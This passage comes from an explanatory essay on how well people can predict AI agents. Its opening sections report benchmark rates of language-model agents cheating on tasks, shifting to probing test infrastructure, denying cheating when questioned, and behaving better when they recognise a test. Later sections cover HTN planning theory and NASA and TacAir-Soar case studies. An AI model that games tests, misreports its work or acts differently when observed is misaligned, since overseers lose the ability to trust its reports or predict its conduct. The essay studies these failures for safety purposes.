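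The security company Gray Swan measures how often this happens across 25 scenarios and 20 models. The rates below, averaged over the scenarios, come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's report on it:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
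| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

"Language-model agents cheat" is thus a poor forecast for some models and a good one for others. The developer's name isn't much of a guide either, given how much Google DeepMind's three models differ. A shop that switches models needs new tests, even if it keeps exactly the same instructions.

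The rates also depend on the scenarios. An average of 4% could mean that an agent cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a different benchmark, still in development, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, nearly all in two environments. Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on that benchmark, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's tests. Both benchmarks may be accurate for their own scenarios, but a shop would still have to judge which one's scenarios are more like its refund requests.

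Instructions against cheating help, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three different prompts and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A rule can therefore change which shortcut an agent takes, and a tester who checks only for the old shortcut will overestimate the improvement.

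An agent that rarely cheats when working alone might behave differently in a team, because a teammate's accepted cheat can become part of the agent's context. An organization that plans to run several agents together would have to test them together.

Some cheating also goes undetected. In its tests of July 2026, AISI used a language model to read each run and flag any action that was outside the scope of the task or broke its rules. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in those tests cheated and that most denied it when asked. Kouremetis notes that earlier audits found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one well-known set of hacking exercises and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. In his own baseline tests, 37.1%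 of successful runs involved cheating. The tests and models differed, so closer auditing may explain only part of the gap.

### Agents that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A highly aware agent can still be predictable from its tests if it is also invariant.

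AI models are now commonly aware that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) finds that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation and that this makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory (Gonzales, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months (Chow, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, 2026).

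It is less clear how much awareness changes behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal workings. A judging model linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way those choices went or how much they changed.

peralice tried to measure the effect directly with a scenario designed to tempt agents into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with one extra line, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a drop of that size would mean that a test which looks like a test can make an agent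 seem much safer than it is.

Tests can also underestimate how well an agent behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. Performance rose when the stated purpose was right and fell when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

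More test runs can't close such a gap. Another 3,000 clean runs would tighten the bound on how the agent behaves in tests, but its behavior with customers could still be better or worse. The shop's refund program could also treat test orders differently, but only if someone wrote a rule to do so, and a reviewer could search the code for that rule. With a learned policy, overseers have to compare test results with records of real use. OpenAI has begun to track the difference this way, but the comparison requires agents that are already in use.

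## Why a readable procedure may not reveal what an agent will do

After finding the rules in a written procedure, a reviewer who wants to predict what an agent will do still has to work out their consequences, know what the names in them refer to, and consider how separate procedures combine.

### When no program can work out the result

Imagine a warehouse with a conveyor belt that has room for one box. A packer puts red and blue boxes on the belt and a loader takes them off. Someone writes two HTN methods for each job:

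```
method pack-last, for the task pack
    subtasks:   put-red, put-blue

method pack-more, for the task pack
    subtasks:   put-red, pack, put-blue

method load-last, for the task load
    subtasks:   take-red, take-blue, take-blue

method load-more, for the task load
    subtasks:   take-red, load, take-blue, take-blue
```

Putting a box on the belt requires an empty belt, and taking a box requires one of the right color on the belt. The planner has to complete both tasks and may alternate between their steps.

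A person can see by counting that this won't work, because the packer supplies as many blue boxes as red ones but the loader needs twice as many blue as red. A planner that tries methods and backtracks doesn't do this count. It tries one red box and finds the loader one blue box short, then tries two red boxes and finds the loader two short. It never stops, even though the belt can only be empty, hold a red box or hold a blue one.

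A programmer could add a counting rule for this case, but *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) proves that no program can handle every case. The proof treats the methods for two tasks as two grammars. In the warehouse, each grammar would produce sequences of colors, and the belt would make the sequences match box by box. If the belt must also be empty at the end, a plan exists exactly when the two grammars can produce a sequence in common. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists. Otherwise the search may never end, and an observer may be unable to tell an endless search from a long one. The result holds even if every method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order.

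Authors can avoid the problem by never letting a task reappear inside its own decomposition. The planner will then run out of options after a limited number of steps. Erol and colleagues cite manufacturing, where workers make a product's components and then combine them. In the warehouse example, the author would have to set a maximum shipment size, because "pack" could no longer contain itself.

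Recursion can stay if all tasks have a fixed order. A program can then fill in a table of which states each task can lead to from each starting state. The warehouse would need only 18 entries, for two tasks, three starting states and three final states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts to track. A more immediate problem with the fixed order is that the packer would have to finish before the loader started, and the belt holds only one box.

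A stricter rule allows each method at most one subtask that needs further decomposition, and that subtask must come last. Under this rule, no set of methods can require equal numbers of red and blue boxes for shipments of any size. *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026) examines two ways to relax the rule. A program can still determine whether a plan exists if some methods put the unfinished subtask first and others put it last, or if the planner starts with several unfinished tasks. With both changes together, the problem becomes undecidable, so a reviewer could correctly find each change harmless on its own and still lose the guarantee by approving both.

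Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, show that the problem also becomes decidable if the planner may insert actions that no method calls for. Allowing this gives up some of the control that methods provide. Erol and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to get to New York, but doesn't want an agent without a driver's license to learn to drive first. In ordinary HTN planning, whoever writes the methods can rule this out, because every action has to come from a method, but a planner that can insert actions might add the driving lessons.

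Some written procedures are easy to predict despite undecidability. The travel methods were easy to work through, and even in the warehouse a reader can be sure that the packer will never put out a green box. An operator can also stop the search after a minute, but then a failed search would no longer show that no plan exists.

### What a task name tells the reader

A task in SHOP has no meaning beyond the methods that match it, as Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*. Suppose a store's refund procedure includes a task called "verify-damage". Its only method requires the customer to have sent a photograph and has no subtasks. A manager who reads the name will probably assume that someone looks at the photograph, but the planner will accept any photograph, whatever it shows. If a programmer later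 adds a second method that lets regular customers skip the photograph, every procedure that uses "verify-damage" will behave differently, although its own text hasn't changed.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against such names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Using them was one of three mistakes by AI researchers that his paper discussed, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. In a passage that levon003 (2023) quotes in *wishful mnemonics*, he considers a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advises calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher can still convince anyone that it performs some part of understanding.

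A reviewer could apply this test to "verify-damage" by replacing the name with a code and asking a colleague what the task does. Using codes everywhere would make procedures slower to read, though. *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* cites research in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work out a program's results faster. But a recognizable name can also mislead readers who trust it without checking the methods.

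Task names can also hide a conflict between two goals. Suppose the traveler from the earlier example has $20 and wants to be at the park with at least $18. An author might write this as two tasks, "have-18-dollars" followed by "be-at-park". The first task is already complete, and the taxi then completes the second but leaves the traveler with only $14.50. Shivashankar and colleagues describe this as a common error in translating goals into tasks, and they link SHOP's disqualification from the 2000 planning competition to the difficulty of such translations.

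Shivashankar and colleagues propose an alternative, the hierarchical goal network, in which methods break goals into subgoals instead of tasks into subtasks. A goal is a statement about the world, such as "the traveler is at the park and has at least $18", so the planner can check whether it is true. They prove that if their planner returns a plan, the goal holds in the final state the planner predicts, so it would not return the taxi plan. They also prove that a program can always determine whether a plan exists. In experiments in five planning domains, their descriptions were on average about half as long as the equivalent SHOP2 descriptions, and the planner performed about as well.

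Some tasks are hard to express as goals. Erol and colleagues distinguish building a house from having one, since a person can have a house by buying it. They also mention a round trip, which ends where it began. Goal networks can represent such tasks, but the general translation adds an artificial fact, "this task is finished", and an artificial action that makes it true. A reader has to go back to the methods to find out what "finished" means.

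*A Semantics for HTN Methods* (Goldman, 2009) keeps the tasks and gives the methods a precise meaning. SHOP2's correctness proof guarantees that a method will never produce an illegal plan, but the person writing a method also needs to know whether it is a good one for its task. Goldman translates methods into a formal language for concurrent programs, which lets a checker list the action sequences a method allows. The method's writer can then state a property that every sequence should have and look for exceptions.

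### When sound procedures combine badly

Goldman's main example is a method for sending a vehicle to photograph a location. The method is guaranteed to work for one location, but with two, the planner may alternate between them, sending the vehicle toward one, then the other, then back toward the first. Every step is legal, yet the plan can be arbitrarily bad. Someone who read the method as a set of directions would not expect this, but Goldman stresses that methods are "not executed as they are written". The planner selects them, combines them and may mix their steps.

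Goldman found the fault by requiring that the vehicle always get closer to its target during an approach, then letting the checker insert extra movements. He fixed it by adding a protection that reserves the vehicle's position for one errand until the approach is over. The vehicle can still do other work on the way, such as transmitting data. The checker catches any problem that mixing in steps from other methods could cause, but it also reports some that could never occur. In 2009 he was still stating the required properties informally and looking through the sequences himself.

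Protections can also fail because of timing. Suppose two methods each switch a drone's sensor to a different mode, reserve that mode and then take a measurement. If switching and reserving are separate steps, the planner could switch to the second method's mode between them, and the first method would reserve a mode that is no longer set. Goldman therefore combines switching and reserving into one indivisible step. A similar timing fault deadlocked NASA's Remote Agent software during a spaceflight in 1999.

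Reserving something protects it only from the agent's own actions. In another of Goldman's examples, a rover cleans its solar panels, drives to a rock and drills. SHOP2 accepts the plan, but a dust storm could cover the panels on the way and leave too little power for the drill. Goldman adds a monitor, an instruction for the software executing the plan to check the panels for dust. Engineers still have to give the rover a way to remove the dust.

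Written rules can also combine with a user's orders in ways that surprise the user. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) gives HTN agents a set of directives that describe situations they must avoid and that take priority over the user's task. Before each action, an agent checks whether it is violating a directive or whether the action would violate one. In one simulation, a user sends five drones to different destinations on a 20-by-20 grid, while hazard zones disappear and reappear elsewhere. Adaptive agents go around a zone in their path by choosing the safe move that leaves them closest to their destination. Nonadaptive agents stop and wait for a new order, and compliant agents ignore the directives.

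On average, the adaptive agents reached 4 to 4.5 of the five destinations, the compliant agents 2 to 3, and the nonadaptive agents 2 to 2.5. The adaptive and nonadaptive agents never violated a directive, while the compliant agents averaged four to six violations per run. These averages come from 100 runs at each of 11 settings for how often the zones moved. Violations were easier to avoid in this simulation because zones never appeared on top of a drone and always left a way through, and every move had its intended effect.

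In the other simulation, a user sends a cowardly game character to collect gold. If a monster is standing on the gold, the character abandons the task. This would surprise a user who expected obedience, but not someone who had read the directive to avoid monsters. Still, reading the directives isn't enough to predict everything, because the drones' routes depend on where hazard zones will appear, and the agent picks arbitrarily when two directives apply at once. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave a better way to settle such conflicts to future work.

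### How well people predict what they can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people predict its output. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants worked with a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. For each model, some participants saw the formula and others saw only its results. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models nearly always gave the same rounded price, so that differences in people's answers would come from how the model was presented.

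In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments. All but a comparison group, which had no model, then guessed what price the model would predict for each of twelve new ones. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. A short, readable rule helped people forecast the model's predictions, but a longer one did not, even though it was only a weighted sum of eight numbers. The finding about the longer formula came from an unplanned analysis.

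The researchers also tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model. It reappeared in the fourth, with 800 people, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual.

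Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from the odd layout. People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would account for the layout, so they expected a lower price than it gave. Their forecasts were wrong, but expecting a lower price may have helped them reject the model's price. Someone who can predict a system well may therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong.

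These were laypeople working with one kind of model, and a trained auditor with a week to spend on a procedure should do better. But specialists also misread definitions. In their paper's main text, Erol and colleagues call a planning problem "regular" if each method has at most one subtask that needs decomposing and that subtask's place in the order is fixed. In a note in their results table, they also require that subtask to come last. Later researchers adopted the narrower definition, possibly because of the note, and according to Tang and Bercher, the discrepancy seems to have gone unnoticed until their 2026 paper. The discrepancy did little harm because the main result holds under both definitions.

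### Forecasting a system nobody can read

The people who saw no formula guessed better than those who saw the eight-feature one. They had learned from examples what to expect. People can also predict a learned policy without being able to read it. Suppose the shop trains a neural network on a million past decisions of its refund program. Anyone who knows the old rules can predict nearly all of the network's ordinary decisions. Engineers can also use a collision-avoidance system's numeric tables to look up what it will advise in a particular encounter, even if the millions of entries mean little to a reader.

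Such forecasts are least reliable for cases missing from the training data, such as a claim above $5,000. A reviewer can still trace the refund program's rules and find that such a claim goes to an employee.

### What reading makes possible

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on transparency to design their experiment. They could see in the formula that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, so they knew which apartments would make it fail. They note that this would have been much harder with a model they couldn't read. Their participants saw the same figure for bathrooms but mostly failed to use it, probably because they were pricing apartments and not looking for faults. An overseer might learn more about a procedure by asking reviewers to find inputs that would make it go wrong than by asking whether it looks right. Reviewers could also write down what they think the agent should do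 in unusual cases before they read the procedure, since estimating prices first seems to have helped in the third experiment.

Once someone notices a fault, a readable procedure makes it easier to locate and correct. If the refund program counts its thirty days from the wrong date, a programmer can find the line, change it and work out which past customers the error affected. Retraining a learned policy might fix the same mistake, but the shop would have to test the policy again to see what else had changed.

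Readable procedures also allow proofs if their authors accept restrictions. Suppose the warehouse's author rewrites the methods without recursion, for shipments of up to 50 boxes. The planner can then try every option and correctly report that no plan exists. A trace of the search would show that the loader always runs out of blue boxes, and the author could remove the extra "take-blue" from the loader's methods.

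## Evidence from deployed agents run by written procedures

The warehouse methods fit on half a page and describe a world with one conveyor belt. A working agent's procedures can run to thousands of lines, and the agent must deal with hardware, other programs and people. Some of the best-documented cases come from spacecraft.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Until then, large ground teams had usually prepared a timed sequence of commands for a spacecraft to follow. The Remote Agent received goals instead, such as photographing asteroids, and worked out the commands on board.

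Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe the agent's three main parts in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. The planner turned goals into a schedule that met written constraints, such as taking a picture only while the spacecraft stayed pointed at the target. The executive carried out the schedule using a written procedure for each type of activity, with a condition for starting, the steps to follow and a condition for finishing. The diagnosis component, Livingstone, used commands, sensor readings and engineers' models of the hardware to infer whether each device was working. If a step failed, the executive tried another written method or requested a repair from Livingstone. If neither worked, it put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

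Either the ground team or the spacecraft's own fault protection could also switch off the whole experiment with a single command. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that, with this safeguard, the Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft only by using too many resources, such as memory and computing time, or by issuing improper commands. The team ran a script that deliberately used up resources to test how the spacecraft coped. Engineers also reviewed the commands from test runs, and software checked them against the flight rules.

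The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of May 17. Controllers soon noticed that the planner was searching along a different path than it had on the ground, although conditions seemed nearly identical. They later found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the copy in the test laboratory. The planner had produced a correct plan for a slightly different problem than the one the team had rehearsed.

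At about seven the next morning, some 20 hours into the run, controllers realized that the executive had not sent the planned command to stop the ion engine. The executive was stuck, but the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. The team used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to gather information and then ended the run.

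### How two tasks came to wait for each other

The executive ran several tasks at once, with the processor switching between them. Two of these tasks took turns by exchanging signals. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print the faulty loop from one of them. In plain words, it reads:

```
repeat:
    if no new signal A has come since the last count:
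        wait for signal A
    record how many A signals have come so far
    send signal B
```

The check in the second line is a sensible precaution. Signal A might come while the task is busy, and without the check the task would then wait for something that had already happened. But the precaution has a gap:

1. The task checks the count and finds no new signal A.
2. Before the task begins to wait, the processor switches to its partner, which sends signal A and then waits for signal B.
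3. The processor switches back. The task has already made its check, so it starts waiting for signal A, which has come and gone.
4. The task won't send signal B until it gets another signal A, and its partner won't send another signal A until it gets signal B. Both wait forever.

Programmers prevent this with a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor is not allowed to switch to a competing task. If the check and the start of the wait had been in the same critical section, no signal could have arrived between them. Goldman's remedy for the drone's sensor relies on the same idea, making switching modes and reserving them a single step.

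The fault had never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing, although the two tasks had gone through this exchange thousands of times. Three thousand trials without a failure would normally suggest a failure rate below one in a thousand. But the order in which a processor switches between tasks depends on what else is running, and Havelund and colleagues say that testers had not anticipated the conditions that arose in flight. The executive's code was readable, but its test record, like a learned policy's, supported predictions only for conditions similar to those in the tests.

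### What analysts could do with the code

Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues had found a fault of the same form in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, a program that tries every order in which a set of tasks can take turns and reports any that breaks a stated rule. In spring 1997, they spent about 12 person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of the executive's code into a simplified 500-line model. Each check then took at most 20 seconds.

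The checks revealed five errors. One was in a background task that watched for conflicts between what other tasks needed and the actual state of the spacecraft. If a conflict arose after this task's last check but before it began to wait, the task would miss it. The analysts recommended a critical section to fix this. The executive's programmers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found the five errors.

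The same mistake then turned up in code written after the 1997 study ended. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve the Remote Agent, so nobody had the task or budget to extend it to the new code.

After the failure in flight, the Remote Agent team gave the analysts the executive's source code and challenged them to find the fault. The analysts knew only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. One group began reading on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because some of them resembled the 1997 error. A separate group received those lines without any hint about the error and built a model of them. By Sunday morning, the model checker had produced the deadlock that had occurred in space.

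The code's readability did little to prevent the fault, even though specialists had described the same error pattern two years earlier. But because the code was explicit, a few people could find the cause in a weekend and demonstrate it with a specific sequence of steps. They suspected the cause from reading the code and confirmed it with the model checker. Nobody has a comparable way to examine the parameters of a large language model.

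Finding no errors with the model checker would have been less informative than finding some, because the analysts simplified the code by judgment and did not prove that their model preserved every error.

### Finding a fault and being allowed to fix it

By late Tuesday afternoon, the Remote Agent team had traced the problem to the missing critical section and quickly written a correction. The managers of Deep Space 1 declined to install the correction because it had not been tested enough, but they approved a new six-hour run, which the team designed and tested overnight. The run went ahead on Friday with the fault uncorrected, since the managers judged a repeat very unlikely, and the Remote Agent met the remaining 30% of the objectives. During the run, some supporting software unexpectedly failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so the Remote Agent correctly aborted the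 engine's startup. Its record of the spacecraft's state was then wrong, but this did no harm.

The managers' caution was typical of the project. In the months before the flight, a board reviewed 66 proposed changes to the software and rejected 18 of them, including six of the last ten. Every correction altered a system that had already passed its tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat those tests. The team sometimes chose to leave a known bug in place and plan the flight to avoid it. Even when an error in a written procedure is easy to correct, the corrected version can need weeks of testing before anyone will rely on it.

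Knowing the written model also helped the team choose its tests. The automatic tests for the planner covered every pair of values that its main settings could take, but they missed a problem that depended on three quantities at once: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next session of navigation photographs began and how long the spacecraft took to turn. The omission became serious when the mission shortened the experiment from six days to two, because the schedule then had less slack and the planner could run out of time before it found a plan.

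Engineers then used the planner's model to identify 25 moments at which a new plan would change shape, and ran 88 tests at and around those moments. They found two more bugs, estimated that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure for that case. This is a rare example of people using their understanding of a deployed agent to predict how often, and when, it would fail.

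### Twelve years on Earth Observing-1

The Remote Agent controlled its spacecraft for little more than a day in all. A later system, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, ran on the satellite Earth Observing-1 for more than twelve years. Before NASA uploaded the software, three years after launch, flight engineers needed 67 steps to obtain an image. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, the software operated the satellite from 2004 to 2017, took more than 67,000 images and issued about three million commands. Its planning system controlled everything except maneuvers and orbit changes. NASA switched the satellite off in March 2017 because it had run out of fuel.

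*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) uses Mount Etna to explain how the satellite's software works. The satellite photographs the volcano, and software on board searches the image for the heat of fresh lava. If it finds any, it adds a goal to photograph Etna again. The planner schedules the new observation and checks for violations of its written constraints, such as two activities that together need more power than the satellite has. It repairs violations one at a time by moving, adding or removing activities, and may have several ways to repair each one. An executive program then turns the schedule into detailed commands and checks each command before sending it.

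Someone who has read the constraints can predict the limits on the satellite's behavior much more easily than which photographs it will take next month, because the photographs depend on eruptions and floods as well as on the order of repairs. To keep an instrument from overheating, for example, the planner schedules a switch-off soon enough after every switch-on. A rule in the executive turns the instrument off if it has been on too long, and the satellite's original flight software has its own protection. Operators on the ground also check the commands. The new software ran on a separate processor from the one that controlled the spacecraft.

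These layers were not fully independent, because engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. This kept the checks consistent with the model, but a wrong limit in the model could also have ended up in the checks. The original flight software was a better safeguard against such a mistake.

The satellite reported its decisions in status messages of at most 248 bytes, enough to record each repair the planner made and each reading that differed from the expected values. Engineers could replay the decisions on the ground if they could recreate the planner's starting conditions. The messages did not include the options the planner rejected or the weights behind its choices. Longer log files contained the rejected options, but operators had to request the files and sometimes piece them together from several transmissions. An auditor could therefore find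 out what the planner did more easily than why it chose one repair over another.

NASA extended the software's role gradually. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006) reports that the team tested each component separately, then ran four kinds of autonomous operation five times each. The satellite went on to make more than 4,000 autonomous observations, and the software became its main planning and control system. The software cut operating costs by $1 million a year.

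Three million commands without the loss of the satellite is a strong record. If each command had been an independent trial, the rule of three would put the chance of a fatal one below about one in a million. But many of the commands were nearly identical, and the other layers of protection may have stopped some bad ones. The record is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system, including its human operators, than for the planner alone. NASA's summary also gives the number of images and commands, but not how often the software did something its operators hadn't expected.

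Scientists wrote the system's early rules for recognizing ice, water and lava by inspecting images, but the team also trained classifiers on labeled examples, and one of these classifiers flew for over a dozen years. A classifier's output could help determine where the satellite looked next, but the planner still had to fit the new observation within its written constraints. The longest of these records is therefore of a learned component inside a written procedure, an arrangement that many firms now use for language models.

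### The simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar

TacAir-Soar is a program that flies simulated military aircraft. Its developers built it on Soar, a general system for building agents from rules. A rule might propose a turn when an enemy aircraft comes within a certain distance. When several rules apply at once, the program chooses among their proposals. It also breaks large goals, such as intercepting an aircraft, into smaller ones.

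*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar, a program that by 1999 could carry out most of the missions the US military flies with fixed-wing aircraft. In its largest test, a US military training exercise in 1997 that ran continuously for 48 hours, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft. The exercise showed that the program could run at that scale, but not whether anyone could have predicted how its pilots would fly.

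Customers wanted to verify the pilots' behavior. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison explain in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that the developers linked rules to the documents behind them, including military doctrine and interviews with expert pilots. A reviewer who questioned a maneuver could go from the rule to the reason for it. Developers could also inspect a pilot's decisions while the simulation ran.

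Experts who watched the system in 1998 could see the data that went into each decision, but they wanted to better understand how the simulated pilot interpreted the situation. The developers therefore built a display that showed this interpretation alongside the resulting decisions. Even with the rules, their justifications and the raw inputs available, experts had trouble following the agent without a summary of the facts it was acting on.

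In a July 1998 exercise, TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties alongside trainees in flight simulators. Many of its aircraft had orders to bomb airfields or attack air defenses while others escorted them. On the first two days, TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did, but were too busy chasing enemy fighters to carry out their primary missions. By the end of the week, they almost always reached their targets.

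Nielsen and colleagues attribute the change to the trainees, who had become better at their jobs and left the simulated pilots with fewer enemies to fight. The same agent could therefore look more disciplined on Friday than on Monday. Someone reading the rules might have worked out that a simulated pilot under attack would defend itself, but to predict how often it would abandon its mission, they would also have needed to predict how well the human pilots would fly.

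Another surprise came when a human pilot led a simulated wingman by voice. The pilot's commands were imprecise, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot told it to turn to heading 270, it acknowledged the message but kept flying in the same direction and asked for an authentication code, because its rules required it to verify orders from an unknown source. Once the pilot gave the right code, the wingman turned and rejoined the formation.

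The pilot had apparently not expected the request, but the developers could explain it at once by pointing to the procedure, and someone who had studied the rules could have predicted it. The rule was also useful because an enemy who broke into the radio channel could not simply order the aircraft to turn.

Besides predictability, the government wanted simulated pilots that people could not tell from human ones. During the July exercise, a human pilot who had lost contact with the flight leader joined a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance before a controller intervened. An opponent would be of little use for training if the trainee could foresee its every move.

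Written rules remained in use, at least in commercial products. In 2022, SoarTech, the company behind TacAir-Soar, was selling a successor for military training that combined reasoning from expert knowledge with planning and learning. The company said it would next add deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward (SoarTech, 2022).

### SHOP and SHOP2 outside the laboratory

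The SHOP planners have less of an operational record, although they are closer to the step-by-step methods in the refund and travel examples. In 2005, Nau and colleagues estimated that the planners had been downloaded more than 2,500 times, and listed projects that used them in government, industry and universities. Most of these were research projects or systems still in development.

Users of the Naval Research Laboratory's evacuation prototype could change any task by hand in an editor. The SHOP planner and the program that retrieved fragments of past evacuations could pass tasks to each other. Nau and colleagues say that expecting such a system to produce good plans by itself would be unrealistic, and that a flawed plan could lead to deaths.

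Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT) used a modified version of SHOP2 in Playbook, a drone control system. Playbook was meant to let people who were under time pressure and were not drone operators request a reconnaissance mission in general terms, as they would from a subordinate. The planner would then turn the request into a sequence of commands. At the time, Playbook had controlled drones only in a detailed simulation, but it used the same interface that operators used for real flights. A European project also planned to use SHOP2 on drones that would watch for forest fires, but it had no simulation results yet.

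Engineers on these projects seem to have found written methods convenient for describing missions, but the projects don't show how often the resulting agents surprised people in use. Nau and colleagues note that most planners in practical use were built for a single job. General-purpose HTN planners were the exception. Deep Space 1's schedule constraints and TacAir-Soar's combat rules were to some extent specific to their jobs.

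### Missing measurements and missing rivals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who built the systems or had a stake in them. They were fairly open about failures, but they chose what to count. Nayak and colleagues say that tests of the Remote Agent on its simpler test computers led to the repair of more than 800 bugs in six months. Havelund and colleagues, who worked for the same agency, put the number at 100–200 in 18 months. The two groups may have counted different things, but neither figure is enough to estimate how many faults remained.

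The settings also suited written procedures. Engineers knew the satellite's instruments and power supply in detail, and military pilots already worked from doctrine and standard radio phrases. An agent that answers customers' letters has neither advantage. Writing such procedures takes a lot of work, and projects that gave up on it are less likely to have published an account of their work.

None of these projects directly tested whether operators could predict what the agent would do in new situations. The Remote Agent's 0.5% estimate comes closest, but it covered only one kind of failure. The other figures describe completed objectives, sorties flown or money saved, and an agent could do well on all of them while often surprising its operators.

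Almost no learned policy was doing the same job, either. The Autonomous Sciencecraft replaced human planners, so its savings show that it was cheaper than the earlier process, but not that it was more predictable than a learned policy would have been. In air combat, the nearest comparison is with a modified F-16 that the US Air Force and DARPA tested against a human pilot. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that AI flew the aircraft in 21 test flights and that the safety pilots on board never had to take over. But those were dogfights in a real aircraft, whereas TacAir-Soar flew entire missions in simulation, coordinated with other aircraft and took orders by radio. Because the tasks were so different, the two records can't show which approach would have been easier to predict on the same task.

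## What written procedures cost when the world does not fit them

Written procedures suited NASA's spacecraft and TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots, but in less familiar settings they are often brittle, meaning their performance falls sharply just outside the situations their writers foresaw. For example, the two original travel methods give a traveler with no money a plan for a 2-mile trip but not for a 2.1-mile one, although anyone who can walk 2 miles can almost certainly walk 2.1.

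Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel, who worked at the company behind TacAir-Soar, write in *Self-Aware Synthetic Forces* that a program becomes more brittle as it grows more complex and when it is used in areas it was not built for. They attribute this to missing knowledge, not to how a program represents what it knows. That seems right, since the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had no written rules and were brittle too. With a written procedure, though, somebody has to add the missing knowledge by hand and keep it up to date.

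### Where the gaps come from

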